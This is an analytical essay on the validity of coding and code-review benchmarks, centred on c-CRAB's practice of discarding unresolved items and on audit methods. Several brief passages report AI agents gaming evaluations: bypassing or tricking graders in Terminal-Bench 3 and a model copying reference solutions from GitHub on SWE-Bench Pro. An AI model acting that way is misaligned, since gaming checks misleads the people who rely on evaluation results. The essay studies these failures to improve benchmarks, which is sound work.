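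No set of tests is likely to cover everything a reviewer cares about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests, even though those tests check for damage to other parts of the program. c-CRAB does not appear to run such checks.

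## What is lost when unresolved instances are discarded

The validation check removed 247 of the 481 comments that had tests, and Zhang and colleagues do not report why each one failed. Some of the discarded items were probably faulty, and the benchmark is better without them. Others were probably sound and described problems that a good review tool should be able to raise.

### Four causes with the same result

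An item could fail the check for four main reasons. The test might reject correct repairs. The comment might leave out something the agent needed. The agent might have had bad luck on an item it usually resolves. Or the item might be valid but too hard for that agent. In all four cases, the recorded result is that the agent produced no passing repair within the allowed attempts.

The numbers alone give a rough estimate of how many discards were due to bad luck, but not how many were due to each of the other three causes. Two identical runs of a coding agent typically disagreed on 13% of the hard tasks that Liu and Han tested. If Claude Code varied as much on c-CRAB's 481 items and had one attempt at each, half of the disagreements, or 6.5% of the items, would be failures that became passes in a second run. That is about 31 items, or an eighth of the discards. If the agent had several attempts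 at each item, bad luck would explain fewer discards.

Sorting the rest requires reading them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has a useful rubric for this, centered on whether a competent developer who had read only the prompt could "reliably produce a passing solution". The developer may use the prompt, the files provided and standard knowledge of the field. If a necessary detail is in none of these, the task is at fault, even if the agent also made a mistake. The agent is at fault if it misreads or forgets a requirement that the prompt states clearly, or if it runs out of time because of an inefficient strategy.

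In c-CRAB, the human comment would take the place of the prompt. The Telegram comment doesn't state what the function should return for `[1]`, but the surrounding code makes it clear, so a failure there would be the agent's fault. Suppose instead that a reviewer asked for "a clearer name" and the test accepted only the name the project eventually chose. No developer could reliably guess that name, so the item would be faulty even if the agent chose a good one.

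### What auditors found among unsolved tasks

Zhang and colleagues did not publish an audit of the 247 discards, but other researchers have examined the unsolved tasks in similar benchmarks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) studies the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The record covers 639 tasks and 28,801 trials. Some trials ran the task author's own solution, some submitted an empty solution, and some used an agent instructed to pass by any available route.

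No agent had passed 125 of the tasks in an ordinary trial. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each of these tasks through the same checks in a fixed order, with these results:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The only way to pass was to bypass the grader | 4 |
| The author's solution passed, with none of the faults above | 78 |
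| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Two of the tasks show how different the attempts behind a score of zero can be. On `iron-codex`, agents failed all 33 trials, and the median failed attempt used about 275,000 output tokens. The author's solution passed, so the task was at least possible. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done substantial work.

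Some of the 78 survivors may be invalid. For 53 of them, the record contains only one run of the author's solution. More importantly, the checks would not detect a test that rejects other correct solutions, because the author's solution passes such a test. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues make the same point about their label. The same limit applies to c-CRAB's discarded instances, whose tests all accept the project's own revision.

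The record also includes 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark, which a language model sorted by main reason for rejection. Agents passed an average of 17% of trials on tasks rejected as ambiguous, and 18% on tasks that were broken or gave inconsistent results. The average was 10% on tasks that were too hard or had an overly specific grader. Genuinely hard tasks can have pass rates in the same range, so a low pass rate does not identify the cause. Tasks with graders that agents could trick had an average pass rate of 41%, and many of those would meet a requirement of only one pass.

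SWE-bench Verified offers more evidence about overly strict tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

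- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct repairs.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

One of the strict tests concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could fix the diagrams correctly and still fail with an import error before the tests examined its work. In a task from SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

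Human developers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for these faults, with three people reviewing each task. The remaining faults became easier to find once strong agents wrote reasonable repairs that the tests rejected. Discarding failures has the benefit of removing such tasks, and c-CRAB's check should provide it too. c-CRAB would probably discard an instance whose test looked for `get_annotation` unless the reviewer's comment included that name.

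### Unsolved tasks that later agents passed

OpenAI's February report recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that advice after auditing the 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of them for closer study. Agents investigated and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

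Over eight months, the pass rate of the leading models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or from about 170 tasks to 587. If the benchmark's designers had discarded every task that the best model failed at the start, they would have lost about 561 tasks. A leading model passed at least 417 of those (74%) eight months later.

Some of the later passes don't show that the task was sound. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the 587 passes were on broken tasks. Tests that cover too little can accept an incomplete repair, and an agent may also find the answer elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that, while the benchmark was being revised, one leading model was found to have copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them.

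A model may also reproduce an answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. The parameter's name appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning, along with the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

c-CRAB also uses public projects, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have seen some of the finished code during training. It could then have passed a test by remembering a detail that the human comment left out. The item would survive the check, but a review tool would need to supply that detail, or the fixing agent would need to remember it again. The check can therefore keep some faulty items as well as discard sound ones.

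*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives better evidence that faults in the tasks, rather than difficulty, explained many of the remaining failures. In one task, an agent had to make Vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. When the scanner could not read an application's name, the hidden test required it to drop the ending from `Sample.app` and report `Sample`. The instructions did not mention this, and every agent failed. Once the instructions included it, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

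Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had never been solved by any earlier configuration, and all the leading systems now solve 15. In the revised benchmark, which has corrected instructions and graders, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code fails only 4 of 642 tasks, and at least one other leading system solves each of those 4.

The instances discarded from c-CRAB therefore depend on when Zhang and colleagues ran the check. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026, and much stronger agents are now available. These agents would resolve some of the instances that were merely too hard for Sonnet, but would still fail most of those with a missing detail.

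### Why the audit results don't give a rate for c-CRAB

These rates vary too much, even on a single benchmark, to give a reliable estimate of how many of the 247 discards were faulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) to be invalid, compared with OpenAI's 59.4%. The two rates would give about 86 or 147 faulty items among c-CRAB's discards.

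Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as faults to estimate an upper limit, so leniency does not explain their lower figure. Five agents had failed the tasks they examined, while o3 had failed OpenAI's only some of the time. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each task and may have found more faults as a result. Auditors can also disagree about what a developer should be able to infer.

The number of attempts also affects which items are discarded. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty and never pass. Half of the other 900 are easy, with a 90% chance of passing on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The table shows the results if attempts are independent and an item is kept if it passes at least once.

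| Attempts allowed | Items discarded | Share of discards that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 22% |
| 3 | 255 | 39% |
| 10 | 113 | 89% |

When an agent gets more attempts, it fails fewer sound instances every time, so broken instances make up more of those discarded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, such as 100, the task is usually broken. c-CRAB used one agent and an unspecified number of attempts, probably far fewer than 100, so it would be much less safe to conclude that the instances it discarded were broken.

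c-CRAB's items are also unlike those in the audits. Project developers usually wrote the tests in SWE-bench, whereas GPT-5.2 wrote c-CRAB's tests with access to the project's revised code. That could make c-CRAB's tests stricter, especially as 82% of those that survived the check inspect the code without running it. On the other hand, each c-CRAB test covers a single comment. There may be fewer cases like the SymPy task, in which the tests cover three issues and the description only one.

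The largest difference between c-CRAB and the other benchmarks is probably the comments. A review comment is part of a conversation between people looking at the same lines, so it can leave out context that a GitHub issue needs to make sense to someone who has not seen the problem. Vague comments may therefore account for more of c-CRAB's discards than vague instructions do in the other benchmarks, though nobody has measured this.

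### What the discards could do to the scores

The comments from each review tool led to a known number of passes on the 234 items that remain. Nobody knows how many of the 247 discarded items would have passed with the same tool's comments. If that number is x, Claude Code's score on all 481 items would be:

(75 + x) / 481, where x is between 0 and 247

At one extreme, the fixing agent would fail all the discarded items. At the other, it would pass them all.

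| Review tool | Tests passed | Published score (of 234) | Lowest possible (of 481) | Highest possible (of 481) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 75 | 32.1% | 15.6% | 66.9% |
| Devin Review | 58 | 24.8% | 12.1% | 63.4% |
| PR-Agent | 54 | 23.1% | 11.2% | 62.6% |
| Codex | 47 | 20.1% | 9.8% | 61.1% |

All four ranges overlap almost completely, so the published results do not establish which tool would do best on the full set. The ranges do not include the variation from rerunning the fixing agent.

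The true scores are probably much nearer the bottom of these ranges than the top. The fixing agent failed on every discarded item when given the human comment, so a review tool's comment would have to work where the human one did not. That could happen if the tool described a fault more clearly than the reviewer did, or if the agent happened to succeed on another attempt. In LEDGE, the image-editing study by Agarwal and colleagues, an ordinary critic's instructions worked for 7% of the pictures that the correct instructions did not fix. If the same share applied here, 17 of the discarded items would pass, and Claude Code would score 19.1%. Image editing is only a loose guide to code review, but the calculation shows why a score anywhere near 67% is unlikely.

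Codex would also need an unusual result to overtake Claude Code. It passed 28 fewer of the retained tests, so it would have to pass at least 29 more of the discarded ones than Claude Code did. It would then lead by 11.7 percentage points on the discarded tests, after trailing by 12.0 points on the retained ones. This is possible, particularly because Claude Code was also the fixing agent and so helped determine which tests were retained, but the results contain no evidence of it. The order of Devin Review and PR-Agent is much less certain, because a difference of five passes on the discarded tests would be enough to reverse it.

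The score on every valid item would be a better target than the score on all 481 items, because some of those are faulty. If all 234 retained items and v of the discarded ones are valid, Claude Code's score on the valid items lies between 75/(234 + v) and (75 + v)/(234 + v). With v = 100, the range is 22.5% to 52.4%, compared with 14.1% to 44.0% for Codex.

Claude Code would be certain to stay ahead of Codex only if v were below 28, meaning that at least 220 of the 247 discarded instances (89%) were invalid. None of the audits found a fault rate that high among unsolved tasks. The ranking probably holds, but this conclusion assumes that the tools behave similarly on the discarded instances.

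Discarding unresolved instances also affects the comparison with human reviewers. Counting those instances as failures would lower the human score from 100% to 48.6%, and could lower the four tools' combined score from 41.5% to as little as 20.2%. The ratio between the two scores might not change much.

### How the topics can shift

Discarding items can also change a score by changing the mix of topics. Suppose half of the comments concern robustness and half concern design, and a review tool's comments lead to passing repairs for 40% of the robustness problems and 10% of the design problems. The tool's overall score is 25%. If 60% of the items that remain after a check concern robustness, the score rises to 28% even though the tool does no better on either topic.

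Zhang and colleagues do not report how many comments the check removed from each of their ten topics, and the mix of topics could have shifted either way. Design comments often require an agent to understand several parts of a project, and agents tend to do worse on widely spread changes, so the check may have removed many of them. Maintainability comments can be difficult for the same reason, but some request a simple change, such as a new name, that a fixing agent can easily make. If the check removed more comments on these two topics, where the review tools did poorly, the benchmark makes the tools look better than they would on an ordinary mix of comments.

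Within each topic, the surviving comments probably also contain more explicit instructions than human reviews usually do, because the check favours comments that prescribe the change, as the PostHog reviewer's did. An experienced reviewer may deliberately leave the choice of fix to the author, who knows the code better.

SWE-bench Verified shows how much selection can narrow a benchmark. Its annotators removed more than two thirds of the tasks they examined, keeping those with clear descriptions and suitable tests. They estimated that 91% of the remaining tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Brand and Denain attribute these short times partly to the original choice of issues, which favoured small bugs with tests, and partly to the annotators, who removed tasks that were unclear but might have been possible with more context. Engineers often have to work out what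 an unclear request means, which the benchmark hardly tests.

### Filters that remove different items

Some benchmarks do the reverse of c-CRAB and remove tasks that models solve. In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Guo behind CodeFuse-CR-Bench) built a set of 362 questions about large collections of workplace documents. They gave each candidate question to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and discarded it if all three answered correctly.

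This raises scores for nobody, but it could be unfair to the models on the panel, since every surviving question had defeated at least one of them. To test for this, the AGORA team took 102 of the discarded questions and gave them to two strong models that had not been on the panel:

| Model | Correct on discarded questions | Correct on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 59.4% |
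| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 50.0% |

The discarded questions were therefore easy for strong models in general, not just for the panel. This is good evidence about what the filter removed, but weaker evidence that the retained questions are fair, because a panel model could have failed some of them by chance, and each chance failure helped keep a question in the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a similar test of c-CRAB's discarded items with another company's agent, and the results of one would be harder to interpret. If the other agent passed most of the items, then most were probably sound, and Claude Code had failed by chance or because it was not good enough. If the other agent failed them too, they might be faulty or just difficult for both agents.

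The two filters also have opposite effects on the share of faulty items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the answer key, and the models solve half of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. Removing the solved questions leaves 475 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 9.5%. A check like c-CRAB's would keep the 475 solved questions and remove the 50 faulty ones, along with the other 475 sound ones.

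A benchmark that removes easy items needs a separate check for faulty ones. AGORA had Codex attempt each remaining question with and without the intended reasoning, and then had people review the questions. All eight evaluated models still failed the same 56 questions in the finished set. On a sample of 40 questions, human annotators answered 82.5% correctly, compared with 60.0% for the strongest model. Most of the sampled questions were therefore answerable, though some could still be faulty.

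Pereira and colleagues used another filter for CR-Bench-v2. They took bug fixes from SWE-bench and looked for the earlier pull requests that had introduced the bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 first judged whether a more careful review of the earlier change might have prevented each problem. They told it to keep fixes for crashes, errors and other incorrect behaviour that a previous change had introduced, and to discard everything else, including performance improvements and documentation.

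Pereira and colleagues then removed bugs that they could not trace to exactly one pull request. After this step, 584 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench and 174 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified remained. They do not report how many tasks each step removed.

The benchmark's paper acknowledges that Claude's filter "may exclude defects that a human reviewer could catch". If Claude fails to see how a review could have revealed a bug, the filter removes that bug from the benchmark and no review tool is tested on it. The review tools are also language models and may overlook the same kinds of bug, so the filter could make them look more capable than they are, though their best score is still only about 33%.

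c-CRAB requires its fixing agent to actually repair a bug, which is much better evidence that an item is possible than Claude's opinion of the bug, which CR-Bench-v2 uses as its filter. But c-CRAB has to leave out bugs that are easy to detect but too hard for its agent to fix. CR-Bench-v2 can include those bugs because its score requires only detection.

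## Ways to separate feedback from agent limits without discarding instances

Benchmark designers can keep an instance that the fixing agent fails if they have another way to account for the failure. They can measure how the agent performs with good feedback and with no feedback, compare several agents, or look for the cause of the failure. The cost estimates below are for c-CRAB's 481 comments with tests, spread over 339 pull requests. They assume the $0.40 per run that Liu and Han paid for Claude Opus 5.5.

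### Scoring between a floor and a ceiling

This method needs two extra runs on every pull request. In one, the fixing agent receives the reference comments, and the share of tests it passes is the ceiling. In the other, it receives an uninformative review, and the share it passes is the floor. Both runs should match the conditions of the evaluation. The agent should therefore get all the human comments on a pull request at once, just as Zhang and colleagues give it a tool's whole review. The earlier formula for q, with the ceiling as a and the floor as b, then gives the tool's score:

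normalised score = (tool − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the tool's reviews helped no more than an uninformative review would, and a score of 1 means they helped as much as the human comments. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which two agents use the same tool's reviews on 400 tests.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 40 (10%) | 100 (25%) |
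| Tool | 100 (25%) | 175 (44%) |
| Ceiling | 200 (50%) | 300 (75%) |
| Normalised score | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The raw score rises by 19 points with the stronger agent, although the reviews are the same, while the normalised score does not change. Real normalised scores would rarely match so exactly, since a stronger agent may also make better use of a vague comment.

Faulty items have little effect on this score. An item whose test rejects every repair adds nothing to any of the three counts, so it has no effect. A fault that the agent always repairs without help adds one to each count, which cancels out. In effect, each item counts in proportion to how much the reference comment improves the agent's chance of passing.

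But sound items that are too hard for the agent also cancel out. Keeping them avoids selecting items based on lucky runs, but it doesn't show how well the tool reviews those problems. Only a stronger agent can make them affect the score. A test like PostHog's also still penalizes a tool that suggests a different fix.

The two extra runs on each pull request would cost about $270 per fixing agent. The normalised score is also less precise than the raw one. In the example with the weaker agent, the tool's raw score has a standard error of about 2 points. Dividing by the 40-point gap between floor and ceiling magnifies the error, so the normalised score has a standard error of about 6 points if the three results are independent. With a 5-point gap, the normalised score would be almost meaningless.

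### Crossing review tools with fixing agents

With only one fixing agent, a tool may score well because its reviews are good or because they suit that agent. In a crossed design, every fixing agent works from every tool's reviews. The invented results below show how such a design could settle whether Claude Code, as c-CRAB's fixing agent, favours its own reviews.

| Reviews written by | Claude Code makes the repairs | Codex makes the repairs |
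|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35% | 30% |
| Codex | 20% | 25% |

Averaged over the two agents, Claude Code's reviews score 32.5% and Codex's score 22.5%, a difference of 10 points. Averaged over the reviews, both agents score 27.5%, so they are equally good at repairs. Each agent scores 2.5 points higher with its own reviews than these averages predict (35% instead of 32.5% for Claude Code), which statisticians call an interaction. In a benchmark like c-CRAB, which has only the left-hand column, where Claude Code makes the repairs, the lead of Claude Code's reviews would be 15 points.

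An interaction between agent and review tool can occur without favouritism, because an agent that turns more good reviews into passing repairs will show a larger gap between any two tools. Also testing each agent with an uninformative review and with the reference comments gives it a floor and a ceiling, and normalising scores to that range can correct for this.

Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. With 234 tests, each cell has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between the two gaps (15 and 5 points here) has a standard error of about 6 points. Running two agents with six sources of feedback (four tools, the reference comments and an uninformative review) on the full set would take 4,068 runs and cost about $1,600. Each tool would need to write its reviews only once.

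Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a partly crossed design in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. They ran 12 models on 61 programming tasks under three conditions, for 2,196 runs in all. In one condition, the model received its requirements in stages. In another, it also received reports of what was still failing, with up to two corrections per stage. The reports raised the average completion rate from 51.6% to 64.1%.

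The gain varied greatly between models. Grok 4.6 improved by 26.2 points, while GPT-6 Astra and Hy3 each improved by 3.3. GPT-6 Astra had less to gain because it already completed 68.9% of the tasks without corrections, but Hy3 completed only 32.8% and still made little use of the corrections. A gain of 3.3 points is two tasks, so chance could explain either model's result. Averaging across models would hide these differences. The experiment did not compare sources of feedback. The models also did not all receive the same feedback, because the reports described each model's own failures.

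*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer finds more problems when it can read the full record of how an agent wrote the code. The experiment paired each of three coding agents with each of two review harnesses. Average recall rose from 23.0% to 25.9% with the record, but recall improved in only four of the six combinations, so a study of one combination could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. No agent repaired the code after the reviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can act on the feedback.

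### Using a panel of agents

Using a panel of agents to choose items makes the choice less dependent on any one agent. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents cope with flawed instructions, such as a missing value or a false assumption. They first gave the tasks with complete instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and kept the 350 tasks that at least two of the three solved. They then added the flaws. They wanted later failures to be "attributed to cooperative breakdowns rather than the intrinsic unsolvability of the tasks".

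This method still discards items, but a single lucky run is no longer enough to keep an item. In the earlier example of 1,000 easy and hard items, requiring at least two of three equally able agents to pass would keep 594 items, with a ceiling of 79%. If only one of the three had to pass, the ceiling would be 66%.

The models that Bao and colleagues then evaluated still failed many of the tasks with clean instructions. Their scores ranged from 57.7% to 91.8% on database and operating-system tasks, and from 41.9% to 84.6% on tasks using online services. On the online services, GPT-OSS-120B failed 59% of the tasks when the instructions had missing or distracting details and 58% when they were clean, so it would be a mistake to blame the flawed instructions for the 59%.

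Bao and colleagues avoid this mistake by measuring each model's clean score and reporting the relative drop, 1 − flawed/clean. The drop was only 2.7% for GPT-OSS-120B in this case, but 49% for GPT-5.2 with the same kind of flaw in database and operating-system tasks. The clean score serves as a ceiling, but there is no floor.

Running three agents on all 481 of c-CRAB's comments would cost about $580. The designers could then keep every benchmark item and record how many agents passed it. A comment that agents from three companies all failed to use would be a better candidate for inspection than one that only Claude Code failed to use. But the agents may share a weakness, so failure by all three would not prove that the item is faulty.

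### Control runs and hints

Control runs test for particular causes of failure. The Terminal-Bench 3 record that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined includes 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309 runs with an empty solution. A reference run shows whether the grader accepts the intended solution, and an empty run shows whether it rejects an empty one. Neither run requires a model, so both are inexpensive. In another 4,668 runs, agents looked for ways to trick the grader.

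Lue Chee Lip and colleagues labelled each unsolved task by the first check that matched, or as "uncertified" if the evidence was insufficient. They do not count uncertified tasks as evidence of what agents cannot do because, they write, "uncertainty should not be converted into hardness".

c-CRAB's fail-then-pass rule already amounts to one run of each basic control. Repeating these runs would reveal unstable tests. An empty solution is different from an empty review, though. With an empty solution, nobody edits the code, and the result shows whether the test is too easy. With an empty review, the agent edits the code without help, and the result shows whether it needed the review.

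A reference solution cannot show that a test is too strict, so someone also has to read the agents' failed attempts, and judgments about those attempts are less reliable. In Terminal-Bench 3, a panel of model judges agreed with the human labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also propose a ladder of hints, set in advance, but did not test it. The agent would attempt a task repeatedly with the same model, tools, budget and grader, receiving a little more information each time. If a small hint reliably turned failure into success, the original instructions had probably left something out. If the agent needed extensive guidance, the task was probably hard for it.

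For example, suppose the PostHog reviewer had written only that 200 characters might be too few. The hints might be:

1. The field should never cut a name short.
2. The field should have no length limit.
3. The field should be a `TextField`.

If the agent removes the limit after the second hint but passes only after the third, the test is probably too strict. If it doesn't remove the limit even though the hint tells it to, the agent is probably at fault. The test result is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

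Testing three hints for each of the 247 discarded comments would take 741 runs, or about $300 per agent for a single attempt at each step. Writing the hints would probably cost more. A method from Luo and colleagues could help draft them. They gave a model the first and merged versions of a pull request and asked it to write comments explaining the changes. Across 100 pull requests, these comments covered 81% of the points that human reviewers had raised.

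### Repairing items after trial runs

Once the designers know why a task fails, they may be able to repair it. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this in *GameEngineBench* with 110 tasks that require agents to add missing features to games. They ran eleven combinations of model and harness, inspected the failures, and revised the tests and instructions. Then they froze the benchmark and had every combination attempt all the tasks again. They scored only these 1,210 new submissions, which kept lucky or unlucky trial runs out of the results.

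La and colleagues kept the 43 tasks that no combination solved. Dropping them would have raised the best score from 46% to 76%. They had good reason to think most of the unsolved tasks were sound, since every reference solution passed its tests in two grading runs. Two experts also checked 195 submissions from 39 randomly chosen tasks and upheld every verdict. Some of the 71 tasks the experts did not check could still be faulty.

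La and colleagues could trace a failed test to a named requirement in the instructions for 819 of the 821 submissions that ran but failed a test. A review benchmark could similarly link each condition in a test to the words in the human comment that justify it. Conditions with no such link would be the first to inspect.

Fresh runs do not remove every effect of the trials. La and colleagues revised the tests after seeing how eleven combinations failed, so the tests may suit those combinations better than new ones. Repeating the runs is also expensive. The highest-scoring combination, which used Claude Fable 5, cost $42.20 per solved task.

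Feng and colleagues tried to prevent strict tests earlier in the process. One author wrote the tests and another wrote the reference solution from the same specification, without seeing each other's work. Reviewers then ran four coding models on the tasks, looked for faults in the failed attempts, and sent faulty tasks back for repair. c-CRAB doesn't separate the tests from the solution in this way, because GPT-5.2 saw the project's revised code before writing the tests.

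Adding a missing detail to a coding task's instructions helps every agent, because they all read the instructions. In a review benchmark, however, adding a detail to the reference comment helps only the fixing agent in the validation check, because the review tool never sees that comment. In the earlier example, where the reviewer asked only for "a clearer name", adding the expected name to the comment would let the item pass the check, but every review tool would still have to guess the name. The right repair is to make the test accept other good names or to leave the naming to a human judge.

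### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them from the same table of results. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that agent i passes item j is:

P = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θᵢ is the agent's ability and βⱼ is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of passing. If the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

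Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, divided an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

The formula was tested by predicting the results of model and scaffold pairings that were not in the data, although each model and scaffold appeared in other pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 93% of the time. Predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task did so 85% of the time.

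A review benchmark could use the same formula, with the review tool and the fixing agent in place of the model and the scaffold. It could then estimate the effect of each without running every combination. This would save money, since Ge and colleagues put the cost of an average run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. But the formula only adds the two effects, so it can't account for an agent that works especially well with its own company's reviews. Ge and colleagues similarly warn that their formula may stop working as companies train models together with specialised scaffolds.

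Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty items with a longer formula:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The value a controls how sharply the chance of passing changes with ability, while c and d are the chances that extremely weak and strong models, respectively, will pass. A sound question should have a d close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, d will be low, because strong models give the right answer but are marked wrong.

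Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and ranked the questions by how much better d = 0 matched the results. They used 114 models and about 21,000 questions, most of them multiple choice with two or four answers. After assessing the arguments for each answer, GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels.

A low d can also mean that a question is ambiguous or too hard for the best models. The method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, whose answers experts had checked. Weak models seem to have guessed on these, while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a list for people to review.

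The method is even less useful for items that every agent fails. Suppose the best of ten agents has an ability of 2. It has a 0.7% chance of passing a sound item with a difficulty of 7, so the probability that all ten agents fail is at least 93%. If the item's test rejects every solution, that probability is 100%. Ten failures are therefore almost no help in distinguishing a sound item from a broken one. A stronger agent might settle the question by passing, but otherwise the evidence has to come from outside the table, for example from control runs.

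Before fitting the formula, Land and Bikel removed 27 questions on which every model except the specialised scoring models disagreed with the answer key. They inspected these questions by hand and judged the key wrong on 22 and the answer a matter of taste on the other five. In Terminal-Bench 3, by contrast, most of the tasks that no agent solved survived the validity checks, so those failures probably had a different cause.

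A review benchmark would probably also have too few agents for this kind of audit. Among the 100 questions ranked most suspicious, 98% had wrong labels when the ranking used 114 models, compared with 71% when it used seven. Combining a few review tools with a few fixing agents would give more columns of results, but columns that share an agent would not be independent.

### A combined protocol for a review benchmark

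These methods can work together, because each covers causes of failure that others miss. For c-CRAB, the procedure could be:

1. Run each test several times on the code under review and on the project's revision. Repair any test that gives inconsistent results.
2. Choose two fixing agents from different companies. Run each one three times on all 339 pull requests with the reference comments, and three times with an uninformative review.
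3. Inspect the items that neither agent passes with the reference comments, using hints to narrow down the cause. Loosen tests that reject correct repairs, and label unclear cases as undecided.
4. Freeze the tests and prompts, set aside the earlier results, and measure each agent's floor and ceiling again.
5. Give every tool's reviews to both agents, three times each. Report the raw score, floor, ceiling and normalised score separately for each agent.
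6. Report the raw scores both with and without the undecided items.

With four review tools, this would take at most about 17,800 runs, including three hints per agent for up to 247 items. The runs would cost roughly $7,000 at Liu and Han's price, or $12,000 to $18,000 at the price per task that Ge and colleagues report. People would also have to inspect the failures and repair the tests, which could easily cost more than the runs. A smaller team could make one run per condition instead of three and accept wider margins of error.

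Researchers have tried several of these steps in other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 3 uses repeated control runs and a label for undecided cases, and La and colleagues froze their tests before new graded runs. Zhong and colleagues measured a floor and a ceiling in SkillLearnBench, which tests written guidance for agents. The hint ladder is still a proposal, and none of the studies described here tests each review tool with each fixing agent.

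It is also unknown whether a review tool's normalised score depends on the fixing agent. Testing this with c-CRAB's four tools and two agents, at one run per condition, would cost about $1,600. If a tool's normalised score differed greatly between the two agents, and chance could not explain the difference, no single number would describe the quality of its reviews.
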